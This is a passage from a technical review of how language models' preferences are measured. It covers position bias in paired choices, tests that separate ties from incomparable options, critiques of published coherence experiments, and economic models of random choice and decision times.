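The options were identical, but only two of the twelve models came near an even split. Nine gave the label in one position more than 95% of the probability on average. In an experiment that used only one order, these ties would have looked like very strong preferences.

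The strength of the habit depended on the wording for several models. When Buchanan and Foster put the portfolios in a compact list, Ministral's reflexivity rose from 0.088 to 0.725, so the favoured label's share fell from 96% to 64%. Rephrasing the question lowered Gemma 2's reflexivity from 0.797 to 0.173, while Gemma 4's stayed at 0.000 in all three versions. Fine-tuning can also remove the habit. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function, they also penalised any gap between identical options, and reflexivity rose to about 0.99.

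For their other tests they had to remove the position effect first. They showed each menu a second time with the portfolios swapped, which they call the mirrored menu, and computed

½ (gap in the original menu − gap in the mirrored menu),

where each gap is the log-odds of "A" over "B". The position effect has the same sign in both menus, so it cancels. The preference changes sign when the portfolios change places, so it remains. This is the same calculation as averaging the log-odds of x over the two orders.

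The orderly rankings described earlier, including a perfect score for favouring portfolios with higher return and lower risk, emerged after this correction. All twelve models also scored 1.000 on continuity. To test this, Buchanan and Foster changed a portfolio step by step from one the model ranked below a reference portfolio to one it ranked above it, and checked that the preference reversed along the way. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, but it was based on 25 sampled answers per menu, so sampling error could explain some of the apparent cycles. A model can evidently have an extreme habit of position and still rank options in an orderly way. This supports the view of Mazeika and colleagues that order effects do not show a lack of meaningful preferences.

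Apart from reflexivity, the models did worst when Buchanan and Foster added an inferior third portfolio (a score of 1 in the table's last column would mean that it had no effect). Buchanan and Foster say that these scores vary closely with reflexivity, and suggest that sensitivity to position also makes the odds less stable when options are added. Their table gives little support for this, since the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, has almost no reflexivity but was fairly stable when the third option was added, while Gemma 2 has high reflexivity and was not.

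### When the habit covers a preference

Position can decide a model's choice even when the portfolios differ, according to an appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper. This contradicts their main text, where they call the position effect harmless because, they say, it governs choices only when the portfolios are identical. For the appendix, they counted how often each of seven open-weight models picked the same position in a menu and in its mirror image, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where they chose the two portfolios to have equal utility according to the fitted model. The 42% figure ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

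Even the last group contained few true ties. After correction for position, the average gap between the two portfolios was still 1.8, large enough that a model would choose one of them about 86% of the time at temperature 1. The fitted utilities were therefore only approximately right about which portfolios the models valued equally. Two different portfolios rarely have exactly equal scores, so most of the choices that position decided must have hidden some preference, however slight.

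The same data let us test whether the position effect has a fixed size. By the softmax formula, a reflexivity of 0.001 implies that Qwen 3 14B's scores for the labels of two identical portfolios differed by at least 7.7 on average. When the portfolios were different, the position effect was only 1.4. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding figures were at least 1.9 and 0.6. The position effect was therefore several times larger when the portfolios were identical. The placeholder explanation predicts this, whereas a fixed position bias would have the same effect in both cases. This is better evidence for Mazeika and colleagues' view than either of their own arguments, but it isn't conclusive, because offering the same portfolio twice is odd and the models may be reacting to that.

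Even if models answer ties by position, an answer by position doesn't always mark a tie. The position effect was smaller when the portfolios differed, but it didn't vanish, and a small effect can outweigh a small preference. Dividing the effect by κ, the strength of the model's response to value, gives the size of the preference it can outweigh, in percentage points of return. This was about 0.4 points for Gemma 4 and about 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

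The reflexivity scores give the opposite impression. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split on identical portfolios, but only because all its gaps are small. If its most likely answer is "A" in both orders, one portfolio may still be better than the other by several points of return. Gemma 4 nearly always picked one position when the portfolios were identical, but if it picks the same position in both orders for two different portfolios, they are almost equal in value for this model. The conversion is approximate because the size of the position effect also depends on the sample of menus. For Qwen 3 8B, the effect changed sign, from 0.30 in the main sample to about −1 in random samples.

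The habit persists when a model reasons before answering. Buchanan and Foster had four models reason aloud, and in all four the position effect grew along with κ. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose faster than κ, from 0.17 to 2.63, so the first position became worth about 14 points of return. Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second.

When a model picks the same position in both orders, averaging the log-odds across the two orders will show whether it also prefers one of the options, and comparing the position effect with κ will show how large a preference the position effect could hide. A corrected gap close to zero could still mean that the model finds the options incomparable rather than equal. Identical portfolios show how a model answers when two options are equal, but there is no similar way to construct a pair that a model is certain to find incomparable.

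## Indifference and incomparability: the small-improvement test

When a model's choices split evenly between two options, a researcher can make one option slightly better and ask again. If the split stays even, the options were probably not equal in value.

### The argument behind the test

The test comes from an argument against the assumption that any two options must be ranked or equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Leonard Savage, who hinted at it in 1954, and to Duncan Luce, who published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. They wrote about preferences, whereas Joseph Raz compared careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist to make a point about the value of the careers themselves. The name "small improvement argument" comes from Ruth Chang's *The possibility of parity* (2002), which proposes a fourth relation, "on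 a par", besides better, worse and equally good.

Let x be the legal career, y the musical one, and x⁺ the legal career with a slightly higher salary. For preferences, the argument has four premises:

1. The person prefers neither x to y nor y to x.
2. The person prefers x⁺ to x.
3. The person does not prefer x⁺ to y.
4. Anyone who values x and y equally and prefers x⁺ to x also prefers x⁺ to y.

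If the person valued x and y equally, premises 2 and 4 would imply a preference for x⁺ over y, which contradicts premise 3. So the person doesn't value them equally. Given premise 1, the careers are incomparable for that person.

Premise 4 is a form of transitivity. Someone who rejects it can accept the other three premises and still call the careers equal, so the example shows only that the person's preferences are either incomplete or intransitive. Defenders of the argument keep transitivity and give up completeness. Neither completeness nor transitivity is safe to assume for a language model, and preference cycles need separate tests.

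### Ignorance, vagueness and unnoticed differences

Some philosophers think that one of the two careers is better or they are equally good, but we know too little to tell which. Similarly, one of two closed suitcases must be heavier or they must weigh the same, but someone holding them may be unable to tell, even after a paperback is added to one. On this view, anyone who accepts premises 1 and 3 is mistaking "I can't tell that it is better" for "it isn't better".

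The objection is more persuasive for value than for preference. The worth of a career depends on many facts that nobody knows, but whether someone prefers tea to coffee depends on little besides their own taste. Still, people sometimes find out what they prefer only by choosing. Ignorance and incomparability also lead to different predictions about repeated choices. A chooser that is unsure of its own ranking should guess right more often as x improves, so it should choose x more often.

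Others blame vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't tell us which they are. "Better career" may be vague in the same way. There are many reasonable ways to weigh salary against music. Some favour the law and others the clarinet, and a small rise in salary changes the result for only a few of them. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. This explanation requires few new assumptions, since everybody already accepts that words can be vague.

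Chang concedes that the argument is consistent with vagueness and that ruling vagueness out takes a separate argument. Part of her case is that we can settle by decree whether a man with 500 hairs counts as bald, but decreeing that the legal career counts as better leaves open how the two careers compare. Her example of parity is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but they are comparable because both are plainly more creative than some bad sculptor. Gustafsson defends the appeal to vagueness against two of Chang's objections, and the dispute is unresolved.

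The dispute is not very important for a study of choices, because parity, vagueness and strict incomparability all allow an even split between two options to persist after one is slightly improved, while exact equality does not. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If so, a chooser that prefers x on Monday and y on Tuesday might be making no mistake on either day.

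The remaining objection is that the improvement may be too small to notice, like one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. Premise 2 partly answers this, since a person who prefers x⁺ to x must have noticed the difference. But those two legal careers differ only in salary. In a comparison with the musical career, which differs in many other ways, the same few hundred dollars could go unnoticed. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* therefore considers huge improvements instead, which seem more promising. If doubling the lawyer's salary still doesn't settle the choice, failure to notice the raise is a poor explanation.

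### The test in choice probabilities

The argument treats a preference as something a person either has or lacks. A model chooses with some probability, so the test has to track how that probability changes as the improvement grows. If x and y started out equal, the logit gap equals the amount the improvement adds to the score of x, and the probability of choosing x⁺ rises from 0.5 as the softmax formula predicts. A chooser that cannot compare the options and tosses a coin stays at 0.5 until the improvement is large enough to make x⁺ clearly preferable. The table uses temperature 1 and assumes that x⁺ becomes clearly preferable to this chooser just above a gap of 1. The last column shows a chooser that values the options equally but has a position effect of 3, averaged over the two orders.

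| Gap added by the improvement | Equal options | Incomparable options | Equal options, position effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.631 |

A position effect can evidently look like incomparability. So can strong but opposite preferences under different wordings. A chooser that picks x 95% of the time under half the wordings and 5% under the rest would produce almost the same last column. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders restores the slope when position is the cause, and separating the answers by wording restores it when wording is the cause. A chooser that answers arbitrarily also has a flat curve, but it can be identified by its failure to prefer x⁺ to x.

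The test can also miss incomparable pairs. A model that cannot compare two options might always choose y by default, perhaps because y is more familiar. Its curve would be flat at zero, which looks like a firm preference for y.

Sampling error makes a small rise in the choice rate hard to distinguish from no rise. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.500 to 0.550 with a significance test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about 1,570 answers to the original question and as many to the improved one. With 20 answers to each, the chance is about 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A larger improvement is easier to detect, and a gap of 1 takes only about 66 answers to each question. But a larger improvement may also move x out of the range in which the options are incomparable, and then the rate rises whether or not the options started out equal.

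Testing for a trend across several steps is more efficient. With seven versions of x, each adding 0.2 to the gap, the choice probability climbs from 0.35 to 0.65. Twenty answers per version would reveal the trend about 63% of the time. In the other 37%, a researcher who treated a non-significant trend as a flat curve would wrongly conclude that equal options were incomparable. It is safer to decide beforehand how gentle a slope counts as flat, then collect enough answers to rule out anything steeper.

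With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the gap between the two options' scores directly and avoid sampling error. But improving an option also changes the wording of the prompt, which can move the scores for reasons unrelated to value. The natural control is a set of edits that don't change the option's value, such as replacing "a kayak" with "one kayak". If an improvement moves the gap no more than these edits do, it has had no detectable effect.

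### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, although they were looking for incoherence. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying a single property. In their example, the original outcome is a human feeling happy for ten minutes. The weakest version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the strongest is a happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

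Another model, GPT-5.5, audited the ladders. To be kept, a ladder had to be clear enough that GPT-5.5 chose the higher step in at least 95% of 42 direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the right order after they were shuffled. The check that each step changed only the intended property was more lenient. Of 146 ladders, 9 passed it outright, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive, and Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones at that stage. One hundred ladders remained after all the checks.

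The tested models chose the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average. Only six of the 21 pairs in a ladder are neighbours, but even if every error fell on those six, the models would still have ordered neighbouring steps correctly about 90% of the time. So premise 2, that the models prefer each improved version to the one below it, mostly holds.

Next, the models compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, ten times in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for 3,000 curves per model. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve monotonic if the rate never falls from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves were monotonic, from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between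 a person's happiness and saving an alligator, its preference for happiness fell between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh.

Ajayi and colleagues interpret such falls as incoherence, since the model seems to prefer the happier outcome to the less happy one, the less happy one to the alligator, and the alligator to the happier one. But a model that cannot compare happiness with alligators could produce the same falls. If it chose each of its twenty answers at each step by tossing a fair coin, the true curve would be flat, but the seven observed rates would avoid any fall only about once in 560 attempts, so practically every such curve would count as incoherent.

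But the experiment used temperature 0, so there was little randomness of this kind, and the ten answers in each order would usually be identical. The score then depends on how a model picks when it cannot compare the options.

| How the model picks when it cannot compare | Chance of a monotonic curve |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 0.2% |
| Follows irrelevant wording, which varies between steps and between orders | 3% |
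| Always picks the first option | 100% |
| Always picks the fixed statement | 100% |

The figure for irrelevant wording assumes that both outcomes are equally likely for each order of each step. The last two habits produce constant win rates, which pass because the definition only forbids decreases. Incomparability can therefore raise or lower the score.

Flat curves clearly contribute to the high scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of monotonic curves, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat. When the model used reasoning, a statistical test found a significant upward trend in only 58.0% of its curves, so at least 22% were monotonic without a significant trend. Many of these may be harmless cases in which one option wins at every step. But the pattern casts doubt on the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. Reasoning raised the share of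 monotonic curves by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered the share with a significant upward trend by 9 to 12 points, so some of the gain may come from flatter curves.

At the other end of the scale, only 10.1% of the base model's curves were monotonic, though 87.4% had a significant upward trend. Small dips in rising curves are a more likely cause of the low score than downward trends, the explanation given in an appendix, because the trend test detects only upward trends.

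Ajayi and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that noise does not explain the falls. One is that the models' answers were firm, with win rates near 0 or 1. But at temperature 0, any gap between the scores, however small, produces a firm answer. They also argue that noise should affect all subjects equally, whereas the falls were more common in some subjects, such as personal freedom, than in others, such as life and species. But noise has most effect on close pairs, which may well be more common in some subjects. The samples are also small, with three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion.

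They also define a direct check for noise. It resamples the answers at each step 2,000 times at the observed rates, and treats a violation as genuine if fewer than half of the resampled curves are monotonic. The paper reports no results from this check, and the threshold would be too strict even for coherent models. A curve with exactly ten wins at each step never falls, but only 0.2% of its resampled versions would be monotonic. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent model with a curve that rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.90, and fewer than half of its resampled versions would be monotonic.

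The experiment is good evidence that models don't reliably preserve a ladder's order when comparing its steps with outside options, but much weaker evidence about how often incoherence is the cause. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be indistinguishable to the models, in which case a fall would reflect an imprecise instrument. Repeating the comparisons around each fall at temperature 1, or reading the scores, would help separate the explanations. If the higher step nearly always loses and the lower one nearly always wins, in both presentation orders, random choice between incomparable options can't be the explanation. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 would be compatible with any of the explanations.

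### Letting the model decline to choose

A more direct approach is to offer the model a neutral option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) did this for the value of human lives in different countries, the subject of the best-known exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o's answers ranked the countries. With a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. These results are compatible, because a model might lean slightly towards one country and still choose "neutral" when it can, just as a person might call two sticks equal when their lengths differ by a millimetre. Slightly improving one option would be a more informative test. If the model values all lives equally, it should save eleven people in either country over ten in the other.

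Neutral answers do carry information. Mahajan and colleagues ranked sixteen values for each model twice, once from abstract questions about which value matters more and once from choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose a value every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. Letting it answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, and discarding those answers, raised the correlation to about 0.7. Forced answers to weak comparisons had evidently obscured a ranking that predicted the model's choices in the dilemmas. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many gave so few definite ones that the correlation fell to zero or below.

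Mahajan and colleagues discarded both kinds of neutral answer, so their correlations can't show whether "Equal Preference" marks ties and "Depends" marks incomparable pairs. The small-improvement test could show this. If the answers do have these meanings, slightly improving one option should lead the model to prefer that option in the pairs it called equal, but leave many of the "Depends" pairs undecided.

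In research on social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option to forced choices rarely shifted the split among models' definite answers by more than five percentage points. If models had used the neutral option often and mainly for ties, the split should have become more lopsided. Suppose a model favours one group in 60% of forced choices, and half of all its choices are coin tosses between equal options. Without the coin tosses, the group's share would rise to 70%. A share that stays near 60% suggests that the model also leaned towards that group on the questions where it chose the neutral option.

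People who decline to choose often have a leaning too. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and allowed about half of them to ask for a coin flip instead. Those who had to name a patient chose the more popular one 83% of the time. In the group with the coin option, the figure was 89% excluding requests for a coin flip, and 77% counting each request as half a vote for each patient. Both figures differ significantly from the forced group's 83%. If the groups were otherwise alike, the people who asked for a coin flip would have chosen the popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, so it would be a mistake to treat their requests as reports of a tie.

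McElfresh and colleagues also write down formulas for several causes of indecision, and these respond differently to an improvement. In one, a person is undecided when the difference in utility is too small, so any sufficiently large improvement to x settles the matter. In another, indecision comes from conflict between attributes, and the score for choosing x is its smallest advantage over y on any attribute n:

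S(x) = min_n [u_n(x) − u_n(y)].

The smallest advantage is negative if x is worse than y on some attribute. Suppose patient x is younger than patient y but drinks more. Making x even younger doesn't change the smallest advantage, so it doesn't strengthen the case for choosing x, but making x drink less strengthens it immediately. A researcher could therefore build two ladders for each pair, one that improves x where it is already ahead and one that improves x where it is behind. If a model that is allowed to abstain keeps abstaining on the first ladder but soon chooses x on the second, a conflict between attributes is a better explanation than a tie.

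All this assumes that models can recognise when a comparison has no answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, using preferences supplied in the prompt. Given that someone prefers a to b and c to d, for example, a model might have to say whether that person prefers a to d. The information doesn't settle the question. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did far worse on such questions than on matching questions with a definite answer. In several settings, they almost never recognised that the answer was undetermined.

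When neither of two bundles was better item by item, all four models nearly always assumed that the one with the single best item was better, even if it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. When no chain of preferences connected a pair, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave an answer anyway or rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight OSS-120B made the opposite mistake and declared pairs incomparable when a longer search would have found a chain.

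An explicit "not enough information" option helped on some tasks. On the questions about chains, it helped Gemini recognize undetermined pairs, but Claude began to choose it even when the answer was determined. These experiments concern other people's preferences, and a missing fact about a preference isn't the same as an incomparable pair. Still, a model that misjudges which comparisons a written list determines may not reliably report gaps in its own ranking.

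Calibrating the neutral options on known preferences would help. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) has a suitable design. Its prompts describe a user who is, for instance, indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model then sees the same alternatives with an instruction either to report the preference given in the description, to pick an option, or to answer from a menu that includes indifference. Because the prompt specifies the user's indifference, the researcher knows when the neutral answer is correct. Adding matching descriptions of users who cannot compare the finishes would show whether models use "Depends" only for incomparability or also for ties.

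### Why confidence does not measure completeness

Mazeika and colleagues found that average confidence, their proxy for completeness, rises with a model's general capability. They interpret this as a sign that larger models have more complete preferences.

But ties lower average confidence just as much as gaps do. Suppose two choosers each face 100 pairs, choose one option 95% of the time on 60 of them, and split evenly on the other 40. If confidence is the larger of the two choice probabilities, both choosers have an average confidence of 0.77. The first values the options equally in all 40 evenly split pairs, so its preferences are complete. The second cannot compare the options in those pairs, so 40% of its pairs are gaps. If training turned each of the first chooser's ties into a strict preference that it followed 95% of the time, its average confidence would rise to 0.95, but its preferences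 would be no more complete.

Position effects make the problem worse, because Mazeika and colleagues report that these effects fade as models grow. At least part of the rise in confidence therefore has no bearing on completeness, because it comes from a decline in ties if choosing by position expresses indifference, or from a weaker bias if it doesn't.

A better measure would start from pairs on which the model's choices split evenly, improve one option by an amount the model recognises in a direct comparison, correct for position, and count how many pairs shift to the improved option. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 but chose $10,000 over the car. A search between these sums could find the highest at which it still reliably prefers the car and the lowest at which it reliably prefers the money. More answers should bring the two sums closer together if the model is indifferent at some price,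 but the sums should stay apart if it cannot compare the car with money over some range. The difference between them then measures that range in dollars.

Some of the material for this already exists. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include 17 gifts of money, from $1 to $100 million, which can be ranked without dispute. Ajayi and colleagues left them out because they wanted steps in quality, not quantity. The gifts increase by factors of two or five, which is too much for a small improvement, but they would show roughly where a model's choices begin to change. A researcher could then test amounts in between.

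## Economic theories that separate the sources of random choice

People also change their answers when asked to make the same choice again, and economists have several theories about why. An even split means something different in each theory, and for each interpretation there is a further observation that would support it. Some of these observations are easier to make on a language model than on a person, while others don't apply to language models.

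### A stable value blurred by noise

The oldest theories hold that each option has a stable average value, which noise blurs at every choice. In the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, an option's momentary value is a draw from a normal distribution, and the person takes the option with the higher draw. Duncan Luce's model of 1959 gives each option a positive weight v. The probability of choosing x from a menu S, the set of options on offer, is its share of the total weight:

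P(x, S) = v(x) / Σ_(w in S) v(w).

Softmax follows Luce's rule, with v equal to e^(u/τ).

In both theories an even split between x and y means that their average values are equal or very close. A third option, z, can confirm this. Luce's rule implies that two options with equal weights beat z equally often. Thurstone's model is looser because some options may have a wider spread of values than others. The probability that x beats z is

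Φ( (μ_x − μ_z) / √(σ_x² + σ_z²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ a mean and σ a standard deviation. Let x and y have a mean of 0 and z a mean of −2, with standard deviations of 1 for x and z and 3 for y. Then x beats z 92% of the time and y beats it 74% of the time. The two rates can differ, but both must fall on the same side of one half, because only the means decide the sign.

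This check is easy on a model whose scores are readable. Write g(x,y) for the logit gap between x and y after correction for position. Luce's rule requires

g(y,z) = g(x,z) − g(x,y).

Suppose the model chooses almost evenly between x and y, and between x and z, so that both gaps on the right are within 0.1 of zero. The gap between y and z is then at most 0.2, so the model should pick y over z at most 55% of the time. If it picks y 90% of the time, no single set of weights fits its choices.

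### How two options fare against a third

Economists commonly assumed that the preferences a person's choices reveal must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute this and use third options to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness, where the person has no ranking of the two options. Their rule applies when the person strictly prefers neither option. The person is indifferent if every third option that is better than one is also better than the other, and every third option that is worse than one is also worse than the other. If any third option breaks this pattern, the person is indecisive.

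A chooser might split evenly between the kayak and the storage account, and between the storage account and a restaurant voucher, but always take the kayak over the voucher. The voucher is then worse than the kayak but not worse than the storage account, so by this rule the chooser is indecisive about the kayak and the storage account. If the third option is a worse version of the kayak, the rule amounts to the small-improvement test in reverse.

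The rule can identify an incomparable pair only if the set contains a third option that compares differently with the two members of the pair. An asteroid strike doesn't help, since the kayak and the storage account both beat it. Without a third option that does, an incomparable pair looks like a tie. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) shows how much the size of the set matters. Of the incomplete rankings that contain a tie, none of the three possible with three options obeys Eliaz and Ok's rule, compared with 54 of 85 with four options and 83% with seven.

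A more basic objection is that someone who is indecisive about every pair they don't strictly rank could make the same choices as someone who has real ties. Gerasimou therefore considers the separation intuitive but not robust. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) likewise finds that the rule puts no further restriction on choices alone. So although a third option that separates two options is good evidence against indifference, the absence of one is weak evidence for it.

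### Exact conditions on choice probabilities

Eliaz and Ok's theory concerns which options a person would be willing to choose. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extend it to choice probabilities and ask when random choices could come from each of the three sources in their title. The table gives an example of each source. The first two examples are theirs, and the third is their general example of experimentation with the rate set at 10%.

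| Menu | Indifference | Indecisiveness | Experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x 50%, y 50% | x 50%, y 50% | x 90%, y 10% |
| x or z | x 100% | x 50%, z 50% | x 90%, z 10% |
| y or z | y 100% | y 100% | y 90%, z 10% |
| x, y or z | x 50%, y 50% | x 50%, y 50% | x 90%, y 10% |

Random choice can come from indifference if there is a complete, transitive ranking such that an option has a positive probability exactly when it is among the best on the menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that this is equivalent to two conditions on the choices themselves:

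1. If the person sometimes chooses x from a menu, they also sometimes choose it from every smaller menu that contains x.
2. If the person sometimes chooses x over y, and sometimes chooses y from a larger menu that contains x, they also sometimes choose x from that larger menu.

The indecisiveness column breaks the second condition. The person sometimes chooses z over x and sometimes chooses x from the full menu, but never chooses z from the full menu. A complete ranking would have to make x equal to both y and z while placing y above z, which is impossible.

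For indecisiveness, the ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked, and an option has a positive probability of being chosen whenever nothing on the menu is strictly better. The first condition stays the same, but the second now applies only if the person sometimes chooses x over each option they sometimes choose from the larger menu. In the example, the person never chooses z over y, so this weaker condition doesn't require them ever to choose z from the full menu.

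Someone who experiments has a complete ranking but occasionally tries an inferior option. Under this definition, the most frequent choice from any menu must be among the best options on it, and the person must never be less likely to choose a better option than a worse one. The definition also requires one option to rank above another if the person chooses it more often in every menu containing both, ignoring menus from which they never choose either. An exactly even split between two options then means that they are tied, while a split of 55 to 45 may reflect a strict preference and a lot of experimenting.

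The conditions for indifference and indecisiveness are of little use for language models, because they depend only on which probabilities are zero, and softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability. So a model that picked x over y 99% of the time and y over z 99% of the time would pass the test for indifference among all three. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that any choice rule without zeros passes trivially, and they treat passing as necessary but not sufficient.

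Relaxing "always" to "at least 95% of the time" can make ordinary sampling noise look like indecisiveness. Suppose a model gives x, y and z fixed scores of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 it picks x over y 88% of the time, y over z 88% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. With a 95% cut-off, x reliably beats z but y doesn't, so Eliaz and Ok's rule would class x and y as incomparable, even though the model has a complete ranking and its choices vary only because of sampling. More generally, Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices from additive random utility models can always be interpreted as maximising incomplete preferences.

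The definition of experimentation is more useful here because it uses the order of all the probabilities. Luce's rule always satisfies it, so a model that samples around one fixed ranking should too. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example that fails the definition even though every probability is positive. x is chosen half the time against y and half the time against z, but y is chosen over z more than half the time, and more often than z from the full menu. The even splits would make x as good as y and as good as z, which is impossible if y is better than z. If a model's choices show this pattern and the estimates are precise enough, noise around a single ranking doesn't explain them.

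However, a mixture of orderings, in which a model ranks the options x, y, z half the time and y, z, x the other half, would also reproduce every figure in the indecisiveness column, including the choices from all three options. Third options can therefore distinguish a tie from a gap in the ranking, but not a gap from two complete rankings that alternate.

The pairwise version of this test is still practical because it needs only three questions, each asked in both orders. Showing all three options together would take six orders, and the results would be harder to interpret because Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third option changes how strongly many models favour one of the first two.

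### Choosing several options or none

Gerasimou's own experiment let people express ties and gaps directly. In St Andrews, 273 people saw 50 menus of two, three or four prizes, each a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. They could pick as many prizes as they liked from a menu. About half had to pick at least one, while the rest could also answer that they were not choosing now.

The payment rules gave people a reason to answer truthfully. Everyone began with £2.40, and at the end a computer drew one menu per person to determine what they received. Those who had picked every prize on it got one at random and kept the full sum. Those who had picked only some of the prizes could take one of those and keep the full sum, or switch to another prize and keep £1.20. Those who had put off the choice now had to make it and kept £2.10, so delaying cost them 30p. Picking every prize was safe only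 for people who didn't mind which one they got.

Gerasimou's criterion uses choices from all the menus to separate ties (indifference) from gaps (indecision). A person is indifferent between two prizes if, whenever both are available, they pick both or neither, and sometimes pick both. They are indecisive if they never pick either when both are available. Unlike Eliaz and Ok's rule, this criterion is robust, because changing a tie into a gap changes the predicted answer from "both" to "not now".

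When offered two prizes, people who could delay choosing picked one prize 75% of the time, both 14% of the time and neither 12% of the time. Those who had to choose picked one 84% of the time and both 16% of the time. If the groups were otherwise alike, people forced to choose picked a single prize in about three quarters of the cases where they would have delayed, and an observer would easily mistake those choices for preferences.

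Forced choices were also less orderly. Only 4% of the people who had to choose fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 13% of those who could delay, counting only the choices they made. Skipping hard menus makes consistency easier, but simulated random choosers who skipped the same menus were almost never consistent. In the summary published with the data, Gerasimou (2026) reports that a complete ranking best explained the choices of 33% of all subjects, and an incomplete ranking those of 22%. The remaining 45% or so fitted neither well. An earlier experiment, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), also found that for most people who deferred and were not fully rational, incomplete preferences explained their choices better than a complete ranking did.

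People don't report ties consistently, though. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, paid 113 people to pick the longer of two lines. For the closest pair, the longer line earned $10.00 and the shorter one $9.67. When people had to pick a line, they picked the longer one 49.7% of the time, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart. Yet when they could ask for a coin flip instead, they did so only 19% of the time. Each person saw every pair five times with this option. In 518 cases, a person asked for a flip at least once on a given pair, but in only three of those cases did they ask all five times. A random utility model has trouble explaining requests for a flip, because two continuous random values are exactly equal with probability zero, so the model gives people no reason to declare a tie.

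Researchers can easily offer a model "either" and "not now" alongside the options and repeat the question many times, but the payments don't transfer. A model doesn't receive the kayak, and a fee for delay would exist only in the prompt, so no real consequences fix the meaning of the two extra answers. A single "either" is therefore weak evidence of a tie, and the pattern over many menus is better evidence. If "either" reflects a tie between the kayak and the storage account, the model should also pick both or neither of them when a third option is added.

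### How long a decision takes

Evidence-accumulation theories describe the process of choosing as well as its result. The person gathers noisy evidence, moment by moment, until the total favours one option strongly enough. In the version that Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, describe, the total starts at zero and follows

X(t) = X(t−1) + α(u(x) − u(y)) + ε(t),

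where α is a positive constant and ε is normally distributed noise. The person chooses x once the total exceeds a limit b, or y once it falls below −b. If one option is much better, the total soon reaches the limit. If the values are equal, it drifts aimlessly, so the decision tends to be slow and the choices split evenly.

A slow even split therefore suggests a hard tie, in which the person weighs the options and finds them close. A fast even split may reflect an easy tie, as between two identical tins of soup, where the person picks without weighing anything. It may also reflect a strong preference that changes direction from one occasion to the next. Duffy and Smith's results fit the slow case, because people took longer to ask for a coin flip than to pick the wrong line.

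Decision times can also reveal preferences that can't be inferred from choices alone. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note in *Time Will Tell* that choices alone provide no information about average utilities unless the researcher assumes something about the noise. Suppose x is worth 1 more than y on 60% of occasions and 3 less on the other 40%. The person picks x 60% of the time, though y is worth 0.6 more on average. Decision times reveal this because larger differences in value lead to faster choices, so the person chooses y faster than x.

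Let p be the probability of choosing x, F_x(t) the share of choices of x that the person has made by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y on average if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_x(t) for every t.

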